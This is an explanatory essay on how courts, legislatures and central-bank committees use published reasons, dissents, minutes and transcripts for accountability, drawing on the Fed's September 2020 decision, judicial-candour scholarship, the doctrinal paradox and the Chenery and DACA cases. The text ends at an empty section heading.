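# Published reasons, dissents and minutes as a means of holding deliberative bodies to account

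## What deliberative bodies put on record and how outsiders use it

Courts, legislatures, central-bank committees and citizens' assemblies reach decisions by argument among their members, and those decisions mostly affect people who took no part. Nearly all of these bodies publish something about how they decided. A court issues an opinion, a parliament prints its debates, and a central bank releases minutes. A citizens' assembly, a group of residents chosen by lot to hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations, ends its work with a report. The record of a decision consists of this published material and whatever the body keeps in its files.

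People usually defend keeping a record because it supports accountability, which means having to answer to others who can examine a decision, contest it and impose consequences. Skeptics usually suspect that people write reasons to make a decision look good after reaching it on other grounds. Both views also apply to AI systems. A language model can produce a fluent justification for almost any answer, and whether that text could serve the same purpose as a judge's opinion depends on which purpose is meant.

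### One interest-rate decision, layer by layer

On 16 September 2020, six months into the Covid-19 pandemic, the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates for the US central bank (the Federal Reserve, or Fed), kept its main rate between 0 and 0.25 percent but changed its policy through what it said. An outsider who knew only the rate could compare it with unemployment of 8.4 percent and inflation of about 1 percent and find it sensible, but she would wrongly conclude that policy had not changed.

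If the body also publishes the votes, the outsider learns that eight members voted yes and that Robert Kaplan and Neel Kashkari, the presidents of the Dallas and Minneapolis Feds, voted no. She now knows whom to question, but she might guess that the two dissenters wanted the same thing.

The Committee published its reasons the same afternoon in a short statement. It expected to hold the rate near zero until employment had reached the maximum level by its own assessment, and until inflation had risen to 2 percent and was on track to exceed that moderately for some time. Economists call this kind of public indication forward guidance. Outsiders can check later decisions against it, but only loosely, because the Committee put no number on "moderately" and kept the right to change course if unnamed risks emerged.

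The statement also included a sentence on each dissent, which investingLive's *FOMC statement says it would be prepared to adjust if risks emerge* (2020) highlighted for traders that day. Kaplan wanted more freedom to raise rates once the economy had weathered the crisis. Kashkari wanted a firmer promise, to hold rates down until core inflation (which excludes food and energy prices) had reached 2 percent on a sustained basis. The two men therefore objected for opposite reasons, which nobody could have learned from the vote tally. Two days later, Kashkari argued for his position at length in *Why I Dissented* (2020).

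The Federal Reserve published the *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* for September 2020 three weeks after the vote. Seventeen officials took part in the meeting, and the minutes call all of them "participants" but only the ten who could vote "members". They give rough quantities instead of exact counts. "Several participants" had preferred to keep the old guidance, and "a couple" wanted something stronger. FXEmpire's *Fed minutes policymakers divided over how to apply new policy framework* reported that outsiders had not known how broad the unease was until the minutes came out.

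The word-for-word transcript, the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on September 15–16, 2020*, followed in January 2026. It identifies the officials whom the minutes count only in vague terms. Staff had prepared three draft statements: A, which made the strongest promise; B, which the Committee adopted; and C, which kept the earlier guidance. Judging by what the seventeen officials said, ten backed B, some with open reservations, five leaned towards C, and two preferred A. B was the first choice of only seven of the ten officials who had a vote. Loretta Mester, president of the Cleveland Fed, argued at length for waiting and said she would have preferred something like C, but voted yes in support of the chair, Jerome Powell.

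Randal Quarles, a member of the Fed's Board of Governors, also voted yes, but he described how the policy might go wrong. If a vaccine arrived in 2021 just as the government was paying out a large stimulus, he said, demand could outrun supply and push up prices. Inflation rose sharply in 2021, and the Fed did not start raising rates until early 2022. Axios' *New 2020 transcripts show Fed's pandemic response* (2026) suggests that the Committee's focus on jobs in late 2020 may have contributed to the delay. Critics can now use the transcript to show that members heard about this risk before they voted.

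She should be careful about claiming more. Quarles was describing a risk, and his central forecast was that inflation would stay low throughout. Several of those who preferred C worried mainly about inflated asset prices, which is a different concern from the one that looks right in hindsight.

### Kinds of record and the choices behind them

The kinds of record in the Fed example also exist in other bodies, under other names. Stated reasons are the considerations a body offers for its decision, whether or not they caused it. A court gives them in an opinion. A dissent is a member's recorded disagreement with the outcome, usually with reasons. Minutes summarise a meeting, while a transcript gives what people said word for word. Citizens' assemblies and legislative committees typically produce a report, which combines recommendations with an account of the evidence behind them.

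Whoever designs a record has to decide whether to attach names. The Fed immediately names who voted for and against a decision, but its minutes don't name who said what in the discussion. In September 2026 the Committee voted unanimously to raise rates by a quarter of a percentage point, but the minutes revealed a split over why, according to Reuters' *Fed policymakers divided over rate-hike logic in September, minutes show* (2026). Some officials wanted to stop energy and other price shocks from spreading. Others saw inflation coming from strong demand, which would call for considerably tighter policy. The minutes therefore let readers anticipate a disagreement that the unanimous vote did not show, but not who would be on which side.

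Bodies also choose how long to wait before publishing. After five years, a transcript is much less useful for holding individuals to account. By January 2026, six of the ten people who had voted in September 2020 had left the Committee. A body can also publish less. In June 2026 a new chair, Kevin Warsh, who thinks financial markets rely too heavily on the Fed's hints, cut the post-meeting statement to 132 words from 341 in April and removed the forward guidance (Rugaber 2026, *Warsh's gamble*). A shorter statement leaves fewer claims to check later, whatever its merits for markets.

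The least visible choice is whether members write the reasons before or after they decide. The Fed's reasons came first, at least on paper. A staff briefing paper of 10 September (Federal Reserve, 2020) already contained the wording of B that the Committee adopted six days later. Courts usually decide first. Judges hear argument, take a provisional vote in private, and assign one judge to write the opinion. Patricia Wald, drawing on her years as a federal appeals judge in Washington, reported in *The Rhetoric of Results and the Results of Rhetoric* (1995) that judges sometimes change the rationale or even the result midway through writing because the opinion "just won't write".

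That check works only when a judge has to write a full opinion. Wald cites figures showing that federal appeals courts issued 7,019 published opinions and 20,114 unpublished ones in the year to September 1994. Many of the unpublished opinions were only a few sentences long. Lawyers could not cite unpublished opinions as authority at the time. They can now cite those issued since 2007, but courts need not treat them as binding. Wald had seen colleagues agree to an unpublished ruling to avoid a public argument about what the law was.

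| Body | Outcome and votes | Stated reasons | Dissent | Record of the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appellate courts (US) | Judgment, with judges' names in full opinions | Full opinion in some cases, a few lines in many | Signed, issued with the judgment | None; judges confer in private |
| Legislatures | Text of the law; names on recorded votes only | No single official statement; speeches and committee reports | Speeches, no votes, minority views in committee reports | Near-verbatim, often by the next day |
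| Central-bank committees (Fed) | Rate and named votes, same day | Short statement, same day | Named, with a sentence of explanation | Minutes without names after three weeks; transcript after about five years |
| Citizens' assemblies | Recommendations, usually with anonymous totals | Final report | Varies; often only the size of the minority | Expert sessions usually public, small-group talk usually private |

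Practice varies a good deal within each row. The Court of Justice of the European Union publishes no dissents. The European Central Bank does not publish how individual members voted, whereas the Bank of England publishes each member's vote the day it announces a decision.

### Why single opinions, signed dissents and official reports exist

For centuries the written record of an English case was a clerk's note of the pleadings and the outcome. Wald recounts that from the late thirteenth century, anonymous reports called the Year Books added the lawyers' arguments and the judge's reasoning. Judges continued for a long time to deliver their opinions aloud, one after another, and lawyers had to work out what a majority had agreed on. The early US Supreme Court often did the same.

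John Marshall, chief justice from 1801, persuaded his colleagues to issue a single opinion of the court. This gave lower courts one text to follow and strengthened the authority of a court that had little. Thomas Jefferson objected that it also hid each judge's views, so nobody could hold individual judges responsible, and he pressed Justice William Johnson to bring back separate opinions. Johnson failed to do so, but he became the most frequent dissenter on Marshall's court. The arrangement that survived, one opinion for the court with signed dissents, gives lower courts a single text and lets the public see the dissenting judges' views.

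Members of the House of Commons long resisted public reporting of their debates. The House treated printing them as an offence against its privileges, and stopped enforcing the ban only after a confrontation with London printers in 1771. Commercial publishers, among them the Hansard family, then sold reports compiled largely from newspapers. Members complained about their quality, and in 1909 the House hired its own reporters. The US Constitution, by contrast, requires each chamber of Congress to publish a journal, and to record members' votes by name whenever a fifth of those present request it.

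The Fed has issued post-meeting statements only since February 1994. Rugaber notes that it released minutes and delayed transcripts in response to demands from Congress.

### Who uses a record, and for what

Of the uses outsiders make of the record, scrutiny requires the least power. It means checking whether the facts behind a decision are right, whether the reasons support the outcome, and whether the body reasoned the same way last time. Journalists, investors, scholars and legislators scrutinize central banks this way. Wald says litigants, lawyers, reviewing judges, the press and ordinary citizens need to know a judge's reasons, because otherwise they cannot tell whether hundreds of judges are applying the same law.

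Contestation means taking a step against the decision, and the steps available depend on who the outsider is. A losing party can appeal, someone harmed by a regulation can sue the agency, and an opposition party can force another vote or campaign on the issue. Nobody can appeal an interest rate decision, though Congress can summon the Fed's chair or rewrite the law that governs the Fed. Ordinary readers of the Fed's unusually full record can do little with it except scrutinise and argue.

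Revision means changing course later, which only the body itself, its successors or a higher authority can do. In August 2025 the Committee abandoned the strategy behind the 2020 guidance, which was to let inflation run above 2 percent to make up for earlier shortfalls. The transcript of the September 2020 meeting became public almost five months after the Committee made this change, so outsiders' reading of it cannot have prompted the revision. However, outsiders had been able to use the statement, the dissents and the minutes since 2020.

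### Three things "the reason for a decision" can mean

There are at least three kinds of honest answer to why the Committee adopted its guidance in September 2020. One is what caused the members to vote as they did. Mester said she did so in large part because she was willing to support the chair. Quarles said that two phrases in the draft had persuaded him, because they left the Committee a way out.

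Another kind of answer gives a justification, meaning reasons that would make the decision a good one regardless of who made it or why. The weak economy and years of low inflation are reasons of this kind. Economists can assess whether they justify the decision without knowing what Mester was thinking.

The last concerns what the body commits itself to, or leads others to expect, in later cases by giving this reason and no other. A court might decide for a tenant because the landlord gave no notice, or because the lease was unfair. The tenant wins either way, but the first reason leads other landlords to expect that they must give notice, and the second that similar leases may also be found unfair.

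People inside these bodies take the commitments in a published text seriously enough to bargain over them. Wald describes judges who would have dissented but joined a result they disliked, on condition that the opinion avoided a rationale they disliked more. Even those who vote on a text are often unsure how firmly it binds. Kaplan thought the Fed could not escape its 2020 guidance without badly damaging its credibility, while Quarles thought the damage would be small. Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed, who had no vote that year, complained that "there is no accountability" because one paragraph made the promise and the next qualified it, so each reader could stress whichever suited him.

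Rationalization here means justifying a decision with reasons other than the considerations that caused it. A judge who decides out of sympathy for one side and then assembles precedents is rationalizing, even if she sincerely believes that the precedents persuaded her. Her opinion may still contain a good justification and commit her court, but readers cannot use it to predict how she will decide when the precedents are the same and her sympathies lie elsewhere.

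Whether reasons were written before or after a decision does not by itself show whether they are a rationalization. The Fed's staff wrote the reasons down before the vote, but Powell told his colleagues that he had been thinking about this exact meeting for months, so an early draft may only have stated what he had already decided. A judge who writes after a provisional vote is still letting the reasons influence her decision if she would change her mind when she could not write a sound opinion.

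Groups add a further difficulty, since eight people can vote yes for eight different reasons. Wald says that most judges will compromise their preferred rationale to win a colleague's full agreement. An opinion that a judge has trimmed to hold a majority may match nobody's actual thinking, so it is a poor guide to what moved any one judge. It can still accurately state what a majority was prepared to sign.

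## Arguments that stated reasons hold a body to account, and the objection that they are rationalizations

### How giving a reason creates a commitment

A man who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry one on other days when rain is forecast. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer based an account of judicial opinions on this feature of reasons in *Giving Reasons* (1995), and restated it in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009).

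Schauer observes that a reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. A doctor who prescribes a statin because her patient has high cholesterol has given a reason to prescribe it to every patient with high cholesterol, though other considerations may outweigh that reason in some cases. Similarly, a court that gives a reason announces something close to a rule. Lawyers, officials and citizens plan around that rule, and a court that later drops it lets them down much as breaking a promise would. Schauer concludes that the court has made a prima facie commitment (one that holds unless something outweighs it) to follow the reason in later cases, including cases it cannot foresee.

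In one of his examples, the Supreme Court gave a reason that it later applied in two other cases. In *New York v. United States* (1992) the Court struck down part of a federal law that pushed states into regulating radioactive waste on terms set by Congress. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the federal government may not compel states to enact or administer a federal regulatory program. That reason covers programs on any subject, whereas she could have written only that this provision was too harsh. Five years later the Court considered a gun law that made local police run background checks on buyers. The government's lawyers argued that the 1992 case was about forcing states to make policy, and that the police had only a routine task. A majority disagreed and applied O'Connor's reason. In 2018 the Court applied it again, to a federal law that stopped states from authorizing sports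 betting. A reader who knew O'Connor's reason had a fair chance of predicting both later results, which no one could have guessed just from knowing that New York had won.

Courts do not always keep these commitments. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948) the Supreme Court refused to let state courts enforce agreements that barred the sale of homes to Black buyers. The constitutional guarantee of equal protection restrains only the state, but the Court reasoned that private discrimination becomes state action once state courts enforce it. Applied consistently, that reasoning would also have covered a shopkeeper who called the police to remove Black customers. Schauer notes that the justices avoided mentioning *Shelley* when such cases reached them in the 1960s, after sit-ins at segregated lunch counters. Critics could judge the Court against its published reason, but they could not make the Court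 follow it.

Judges can also dispute what a court has committed itself to. Lawyers separate the holding of a case, which was necessary to the result and binds later courts, from dicta, which are incidental remarks. Schauer points out that every reason goes further than the result required. When Judge Benjamin Cardozo held Buick liable in 1916 to a driver hurt by a defective car, he could have given a reason about Buicks, about cars or about manufactured goods, and the driver would have won on any of them. Later judges can call a broad reason the holding if they like it or dicta if they don't. Schauer accepts much of this. He still thinks that a lawyer who can point to the court's own words starts with an advantage, because the other side has to explain them away. This is a more modest and believable claim than that reasons bind a court.

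A commitment may also be a bad one. A judge writes a general reason with one dispute vividly in mind. Sherwin, a law professor, reports Schauer's own worry that this exposes judges to several kinds of cognitive bias when they are in effect making rules for everyone else.

### Why someone has to be watching

A body loses little by breaking a commitment if nobody can see the breach. In the 1790s, the English philosopher and law reformer Jeremy Bentham made publicity central to his case for controlling officials. He wrote that a judge who works in public is "while trying, under trial". He wanted legislatures to have a published record of every motion, the arguments for and against it, the result, the number of votes, the voters' names and the reports they had relied on. He thought that people with power always face temptation, and that only public supervision is constant enough to offset it.

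Bentham considered the objection that most people have neither the time nor the knowledge to judge public business. He replied that they would judge it anyway, and that officials who kept them ignorant could hardly complain about the public's bad judgment. He allowed secrecy where publicity would help an enemy or needlessly hurt innocent people.

His argument covers everything an official does, including giving written reasons. Wald explains why written reasons matter so much for judges. Federal judges can overrule elected officials, but they are unelected and can be removed only through impeachment, so explaining a ruling is one of the few ways they can justify their power. Her other main reason for writing opinions is the equal treatment of citizens, and she warns that the two aims can conflict. A judge who wants to appear authoritative is tempted to make the result of a close case sound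 inevitable. Wald writes that an appellate judge "picks her rhetoric to foreshadow the result".

Writing reasons might also change the decision. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, report the standard hope that a judge who must write, and who expects readers, will think harder and keep closer to the law. This hope assumes that the judge has not already settled on an answer.

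### Judges who decide by hunch

In *The Judgment Intuitive*, Hutcheson (1929), a federal trial judge in Texas, wrote that he decided plain cases by rule of thumb. In difficult ones he read everything, brooded over it and waited for a hunch. When ships had collided, for example, the two crews swore to opposite stories, and the best liars were often the most convincing witnesses. He would replay the collision in his mind, with each witness where that witness claimed to have been, until he suddenly saw an arrangement that worked.

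Hutcheson distinguished a judge's decision from the "apologia" for it, the opinion the judge writes afterwards to satisfy critics. In one patent case he told the lawyers from the bench that he would wait for his hunch. This delighted one lawyer and struck the other as foolery. When the hunch came, Hutcheson ruled for the patent holder and wrote an opinion so full of conventional legal reasoning that the sceptical lawyer accepted the result too. He told the story as a joke against lawyers who worship logic, but it ought to worry anyone who relies on opinions, because the published reasons satisfied a reader who had scoffed at how the judge decided.

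This does not make the hunch arbitrary. Schauer compares it to the call of a baseball umpire who has absorbed the rules so well that he applies them without conscious thought. *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition* (Ralli, 2025) likewise treats good intuition as a skill that directs a lawyer's attention to the right place. Hutcheson thought a judge differed from an advocate because the judge follows a hunch wherever it leads.

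Jerome Frank, a New York lawyer who later became a federal judge, gave a less reassuring account in 1930. He argued that a judge's hunches depend heavily on things the law officially ignores, such as his politics, his feelings about the parties and their lawyers, and above all his personality. Frank and Hutcheson were both American legal realists, a loose group of writers who doubted that legal rules explain most decisions.

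Frank took one example from a study by a law professor named Tulin. Prosecutors in several states had brought charges of assault with intent to kill against drunk drivers who badly injured someone. Courts in Iowa held that this crime required an actual purpose to kill, while courts in Georgia held that reckless disregard for life was enough. Iowa's law on reckless driving allowed a stiff sentence and Georgia's only a mild one, so the different definitions let judges in both states punish the drivers about equally. Anyone reading the opinions, however, would think the courts disagreed about the meaning of intent. Frank concluded that the judges had begun with the punishment and worked back to the definition.

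That is an inference from a pattern, and the judges might have denied it. But if Frank was right, the example also damages the commitment argument. Georgia's definition was general, so a lawyer who relied on it would expect a careless hunter to face the same charge as a drunk driver, which the judges may not have intended.

### Wasserstrom's reply, and where it falls short

The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom answered the realists in *The Judicial Decision* (1961). He imagined a scientist who finds a vaccine by writing a thousand chemical formulas on slips of paper and drawing one from a hat. The method is ridiculous, but it has no bearing on whether tests show that the vaccine works. Wasserstrom thought the realists had confused how a judge discovers a result with how she justifies it. Schauer calls this argument the most powerful defence of the view that the result comes first, and adds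 that even in the most persuasive opinions, judges do not claim to describe how they reached the result.

This answer is good enough for several purposes. A losing party who appeals needs to show that the ruling is legally wrong, and the higher court can test the reasons without knowing where they came from. Later litigants who rely on the opinion are in much the same position. Prosecutors and defendants could use Georgia's definition of intent whatever the judges' motives for adopting it.

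It does much less for somewho suspects bias. Karl Llewellyn, another realist, thought judges often do follow general rules, but not the ones in the lawbooks. Schauer illustrates this with a judge who thinks mining companies should win. A mining company wins when it asks for an injunction against a union, and wins again when a neighbour sues it over damage to his land. Both opinions could contain a respectable legal justification, and neither would mention the rule that decided the case. Anyone who had worked out that rule could predict the judge's decisions quite well, but the union could not argue against the rule in court, because officially it played no part.

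The comparison with science also fails in hard cases. Very few randomly chosen formulas would pass a clinical trial, so passing is strong evidence that a vaccine is good. In a hard case, however, the legal materials may support either side. Such cases are common on appeal because people tend to settle disputes with an obvious answer, or never start them. If both results would have passed the test, the hunch decided between them, and no outsider had a chance to contest it.

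The strength of Wasserstrom's reply therefore depends on how often judges find that they can justify only one result. Wald's remark that some opinions "just won't write" suggests that trying to write an opinion sometimes rules out a result, but she doesn't say how often. Experimenters have since tested directly how closely judges' stated reasons match what influences their decisions.

Outsiders' one remedy is to compare a judge's opinions. Suppose the judge who favours mining companies requires the neighbour to prove lasting harm, then grants the company its injunction without such proof. Together the two published reasons expose his favouritism, though neither would alone. Each new opinion limits what he can write in the next without contradicting himself. The commitment argument therefore partly answers the realists, provided that someone compares the opinions and the cases are similar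 enough.

### Whether judges must believe what they write

*Judicial Sincerity* (Schwartzman 2008) argues that judges have a duty not to publish reasons they think are wrong, even to win a colleague's vote or calm the public. Court judgments carry the force of the state, so judges owe the people subject to them a justification that those people can understand and, at least in principle, accept. Judges must publish the justification so that people can check whether it meets that standard. An insincere judge hides her real legal grounds, so nobody can examine them.

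This last step needs more support, because readers can examine an argument even if its author does not believe it. Insincerity affects how the judge responds to criticism. If a critic refutes the reason a judge gave, a sincere judge has cause to change her mind, while an insincere one can look for another reason to defend the same decision. Anyone who hopes that argument will eventually reverse a decision therefore needs the published reasons to be ones that the judge would change her decision over if they were refuted.

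Under Schwartzman's narrow definition, a speaker is sincere if she means to say something and believes it. A judge who rationalizes without knowing it therefore breaches no duty of sincerity, and Frank's objection still stands. It might even be better if judges did not examine their own motives too closely. Schwartzman reports Scott Altman's argument that judges who believe legal rules settle cases are more restrained because of that belief, even if it is inaccurate.

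Candour requires more than sincerity because a candid judge must also disclose information. Schwartzman describes a judge who has two reasons for a result, thinks either is sufficient and prefers the first. If he publishes only the second because his colleagues like it better, he has not lied, but readers do not know that he would have reached the same result without it.

Some scholars and judges think other aims should sometimes outweigh sincerity, such as securing obedience to a controversial ruling, keeping legal doctrine coherent or preserving good relations on a court. Others reply that honesty builds trust and gives better guidance. Schwartzman finds the predictions on both sides speculative, so he bases his own case for sincerity on what judges owe the people they rule over, and he allows exceptions only in extraordinary cases.

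In *A Theory of Judicial Candor* (2017), the legal scholar Richard Fallon distinguished what a judge must do from what an ideal judge would do. A judge must offer only arguments she believes valid, must not deliberately mislead, and must try to show a reasonable reader how she could think her reasons adequate. The ideal judge also discloses the moral and policy judgments that moved her, and searches honestly for weaknesses in her own argument. Fallon once thought that justices who hide such judgments fail in their duty, but he now thinks they normally fall short only of the ideal, even when the hidden judgment decided the case. He applies the same standard to justices who rely on the plain words of the Constitution in one case and on precedent in another without explaining the switch.

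Outsiders can check only one of Fallon's three duties from the published opinion, the duty to give intelligible reasons. They cannot tell what a judge believed or whether she meant to mislead unless private papers turn up later.

Schauer is less concerned about candour than either of them. He thinks people exaggerate its importance, since most opinions argue for a result and do not report how a judge reached it. He is right that an advocate's brief deceives nobody by leaving out the advocate's motives, but that is because everyone knows a brief argues for one side. Judges write as though the law compelled the result, and a reader needs some inside knowledge to discount for that.

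### When every judge is sincere and the court still has no reason

A court can reach a verdict that contradicts its own majority views even when every judge is honest. The law professors Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in the 1980s and 1990s, and it became known as the doctrinal paradox.

Three judges are deciding a contract dispute. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if the contract was valid and he breached it. All three judges accept that rule and apply it correctly to their own views on those two questions.

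| | Was the contract valid? | Did the defendant breach it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the court votes on the result, the defendant wins by two to one. If the plaintiff asks why she lost, the court cannot answer that the contract was invalid or that there was no breach, because a majority thinks it was valid and a majority thinks it was breached. If the court instead decides the case by its votes on the two issues, she wins, although two of the three judges think she should lose.

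The pattern need not be rare. If each judge were equally likely to hold any of the four possible combinations of views on the two issues, it would occur in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9 percent. The reverse pattern cannot occur, because a majority that finds the defendant liable must also find both a valid contract and a breach. Real judges do not form their views at random, so the figure only gives a sense of scale.

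Something similar happened in the Supreme Court in 1949, when a company from Washington, D.C., wanted to sue a company from Virginia in federal court. The Constitution opens the federal courts to disputes between citizens of different states. Two justices thought the District of Columbia counted as a state. Three thought it did not, but that Congress could open the courts to its residents anyway. The other four rejected both arguments. The Washington company won by five votes to four, although seven justices had rejected the first argument and six had rejected the second.

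In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting rule can always produce a complete and consistent set of group views if it meets three conditions that look reasonable. The rule must work whatever consistent views the members hold, it must treat all members alike, and it must make the group's view on any statement depend only on the members' views on that statement, in the same way for every statement.

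Under these conditions, only the number of judges who accept a statement matters. Of the three judges, two accept "the contract was valid", two accept "he breached it" and two accept "he is not liable".

- If two votes are enough, the court accepts all three statements, which contradict one another.
- If two votes are not enough, the court must accept the opposite of each, because it has to take some view. The opposites have one vote each, so the court now holds that the defendant is liable for breaching a contract that was invalid and that he did not breach.

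A court can escape the problem by giving up one of the conditions, but each way of doing so has a drawback. It could vote on the two issues separately and derive the result from those votes. Pettit favoured something like this for public bodies, because citizens could then contest the reasons for their decisions. This procedure guarantees that the court's reasons match its result, but it also tempts honest judges to lie about their own views. B, who is sure the defendant did nothing wrong, could now win him the case by pretending to think the contract invalid.

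American appellate courts usually vote on the result. Wald says that when a panel agrees on nothing else, it issues a bare judgment and each judge explains her own view. Judges dislike doing this because the public learns so little from it about future cases. Yet the separate explanations are more informative than the judgment. Suppose another customer sues on an identical contract and everyone agrees that the defendant broke it. The customer should win, because judges A and B have said that the contract is valid, but someone who knew only that the first plaintiff had lost would expect her to lose too.

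### The case for saying less

B and C both believe that the plaintiff has not shown the breach of a valid contract, so they could also avoid the embarrassment by signing a statement that says only that. The statement would be sincere but would commit the court to almost nothing. In a 2015 comparison of common-law and civil-law courts, Mathilde Cohen argued that judges can have good grounds for such reticence, because giving full reasons competes with other things people want from courts, including sincerity, clear guidance and speed.

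Courts often give no reasons because doing so would be impractical. In the term that began in October 2006, the Supreme Court received 8,922 requests for review and decided 73 cases with full opinions after argument. Explaining each refusal would have been impossible, and a trial would stall if the judge had to justify every ruling on an objection. Juries give no reasons, partly because twelve people might never agree on any. Schauer compares jurors to voters in a secret ballot, whose choices nobody is supposed to check.

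His own theory also offers an argument for silence. If reasons commit a court in cases it cannot foresee, a careful court may prefer to give narrow reasons, or none, until it has seen more cases. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the Supreme Court should practise this kind of caution. *The Age of Mixed Results*, a critical review of his book *One Case at a Time* in The New Republic, explains that he wanted decisions to be narrow, settling little beyond the case at hand, and shallow, resting on no ambitious theory. People who disagree about the foundations of equality can often agree that a particular law is unfair. Sunstein called such results incompletely theorized agreements, and hoped they would leave legislatures and citizens room to argue about the rest.

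The reviewer doubted that shallow reasons give citizens anything to argue about. In a series of cases starting in 1993, Justice O'Connor cast deciding votes against some voting districts drawn by race and insisted that others were lawful, but did not explain how to tell them apart. State officials drawing new maps had to guess what she would think. That gave her more power, although giving shallow reasons is supposed to be a form of judicial modesty.

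*Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), which ended legal segregation in public schools, shows that the depth of a court's reason can affect how many later disputes it settles. Schauer notes that the Court's reason, that "separate but equal" schools were "inherently unequal", condemned segregated schools everywhere and not just in Topeka, Kansas. But the Court did not make clear whether its reasoning applied beyond schools. A review in The New Republic describes lower courts and legislatures divided for years over swimming pools and golf courses, while the justices struck down one kind of segregation after another in brief orders without reasons. A fuller opinion, holding for instance that state segregation marks out a caste, would have answered those questions at once. It might also have lost the Court the unanimity that its chief justice had worked for. The reviewer concedes that a better-reasoned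 opinion might not have met less resistance. He faults Sunstein for offering no evidence on how legislatures and citizens respond to shallow and deep opinions, but offers none himself.

Schauer also defends unpublished opinions, because the loser gets an explanation and the court keeps its freedom. He saw no evidence that judges used them out of laziness. But Wald reports that a committee of lawyers applied her court's written criteria to its unpublished decisions and questioned the choice not to publish in 40 percent of them. One prominent judge on the court wrote 23 published opinions and 31 unpublished ones, while an equally distinguished colleague wrote 34 published and 3 unpublished. The court's judges all sit on the same number of cases, so the gap probably reflects their preferences more than the difficulty of their cases.

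## Court cases that held agencies and legislatures to their recorded reasons

When a US federal agency bans a product, ends a program or orders someone's deportation, it usually has to explain itself in writing, and the people it harms can usually sue. The agency then gives the court its administrative record, meaning the documents its officials had when they decided. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, judges must set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". They ask whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence and whether its explanation connects that evidence to its choice, but they are not supposed to ask whether they would have chosen differently. If the explanation is inadequate, the court normally remands the matter, sending it back to the agency, and may cancel the decision in the meantime.

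An agency can therefore lose in court even when a good reason for its decision exists, if its officials did not give that reason. The rule is slightly older than the 1946 Act and comes from a dispute about shares in a utility company.

### The Chenery rule

The Federal Water Service Corporation controlled water, gas and electric companies in thirteen states. To reorganize, it needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets. Between 1937 and 1940, while the Commission considered a series of plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares on the open market. They paid about $328,000 for shares that would have had a book value of about $1.16 million in the reorganized company.

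The Commission found no fraud and accepted that the managers had paid a fair price and hidden nothing. But courts restrict how trustees trade in property they hold for others, and the Commission thought the same principle applied to managers during a reorganization. It approved the plan only on condition that the managers give up the shares at cost plus 4 percent interest.

In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943) the Supreme Court rejected this order by four votes to three. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that courts had never stopped managers from buying shares merely because they were managers, so the Commission had misread the cases it relied on. The Commission's lawyers made a better argument to the Court, saying the Commission knew from long experience that managers can exploit their control over the timing of a reorganization. Frankfurter agreed that the Commission could have acted on that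 ground, but it had not, and he held that a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency itself gave.

Appeals courts uphold a trial judge's correct judgment even when it rests on a wrong reason, since sending it back would waste time. Frankfurter treated agencies differently because Congress had given certain policy judgments to the Commission and not to the courts, and a court that supplied the missing reason would be making the policy itself. The rule therefore began as a way to divide power between courts and agencies, and not because Frankfurter suspected the Commission of hiding its real motives.

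Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, thought the Commission's reasons were already clear enough. "The Court can require the Commission to use more words," he wrote, but he could not see what they would add. In 1945 the Commission reached the same result, this time explaining from its own experience how managers could profit from a reorganization they controlled. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1947, in an opinion by Justice Frank Murphy, who had joined Black's dissent four years earlier. Justice Robert Jackson protested that the ruling made judicial review "a hopeless formality". He also mocked the majority for deferring to the Commission's experience of a problem that the majority itself said the Commission had never faced.

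Jackson also complained that the Commission had declined to adopt a general rule against such purchases. It had noted that other cases might call for different treatment, so managers at other companies could read exactly why Federal's managers had lost their profit and still not know whether they would lose their own. The complaint bears on Schauer's argument that reasons create commitments, because an agency can satisfy the *Chenery* rule with a full explanation that commits it to very little.

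### Reasons given too late

The Supreme Court applied the same rule against the government in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of Univ. of Cal* (2020). Since 2012 a program called DACA had let about 700,000 people without legal status, who had come to the United States as children, stay and work for renewable two-year periods. In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the department's acting head, ended it on the ground that it was illegal. The Attorney General had told her so the day before, and she was bound by his view of the law. After a trial judge found her explanation inadequate, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a second memo in June 2018. Nielsen repeated that DACA was illegal, and added that it was legally doubtful at best and that there were policy reasons to end it, such as showing that the department would enforce immigration law against everyone.

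The Supreme Court noted that nobody in the case disputed the department's power to end DACA. Chief Justice John Roberts explained that an agency whose reasons fall short may either explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision, which can rest on any reasons it chooses but must follow the required procedures. Nielsen had defended Duke's decision rather than making a new one, so the Court considered only the reasons Duke had given. Roberts argued that people cannot respond properly to an agency whose reasons keep changing, and that reasons given at the time of a decision are less likely to be positions adopted for a lawsuit.

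Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the rule should apply to lawyers in court, not to agency heads. According to the Federalist Society, he considered Nielsen's memo a reasonable explanation that the Court should have accepted. Roberts replied that the problem was the timing of the reasons, not who gave them.

Duke's reason, on its own, did not justify everything she had done. She relied on a court ruling about benefits, such as work permits and eligibility for Medicare. DACA also protected people from deportation, and Duke gave no reason for ending that part. Roberts compared this to a 1983 case in which regulators had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts because they thought the seatbelts would not work well. Their doubts about seatbelts did not justify dropping airbags too. Any careful reader could have found the gap in Duke's reasoning from her memo alone.

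The department could have ended DACA again the day after the ruling with a better memo. Instead, it restricted the program in July 2020 while it reconsidered, and in January 2021 a new president ordered it to preserve DACA. The ruling probably helped DACA recipients mainly by delaying the decision past an election.

### A reason that the files contradicted

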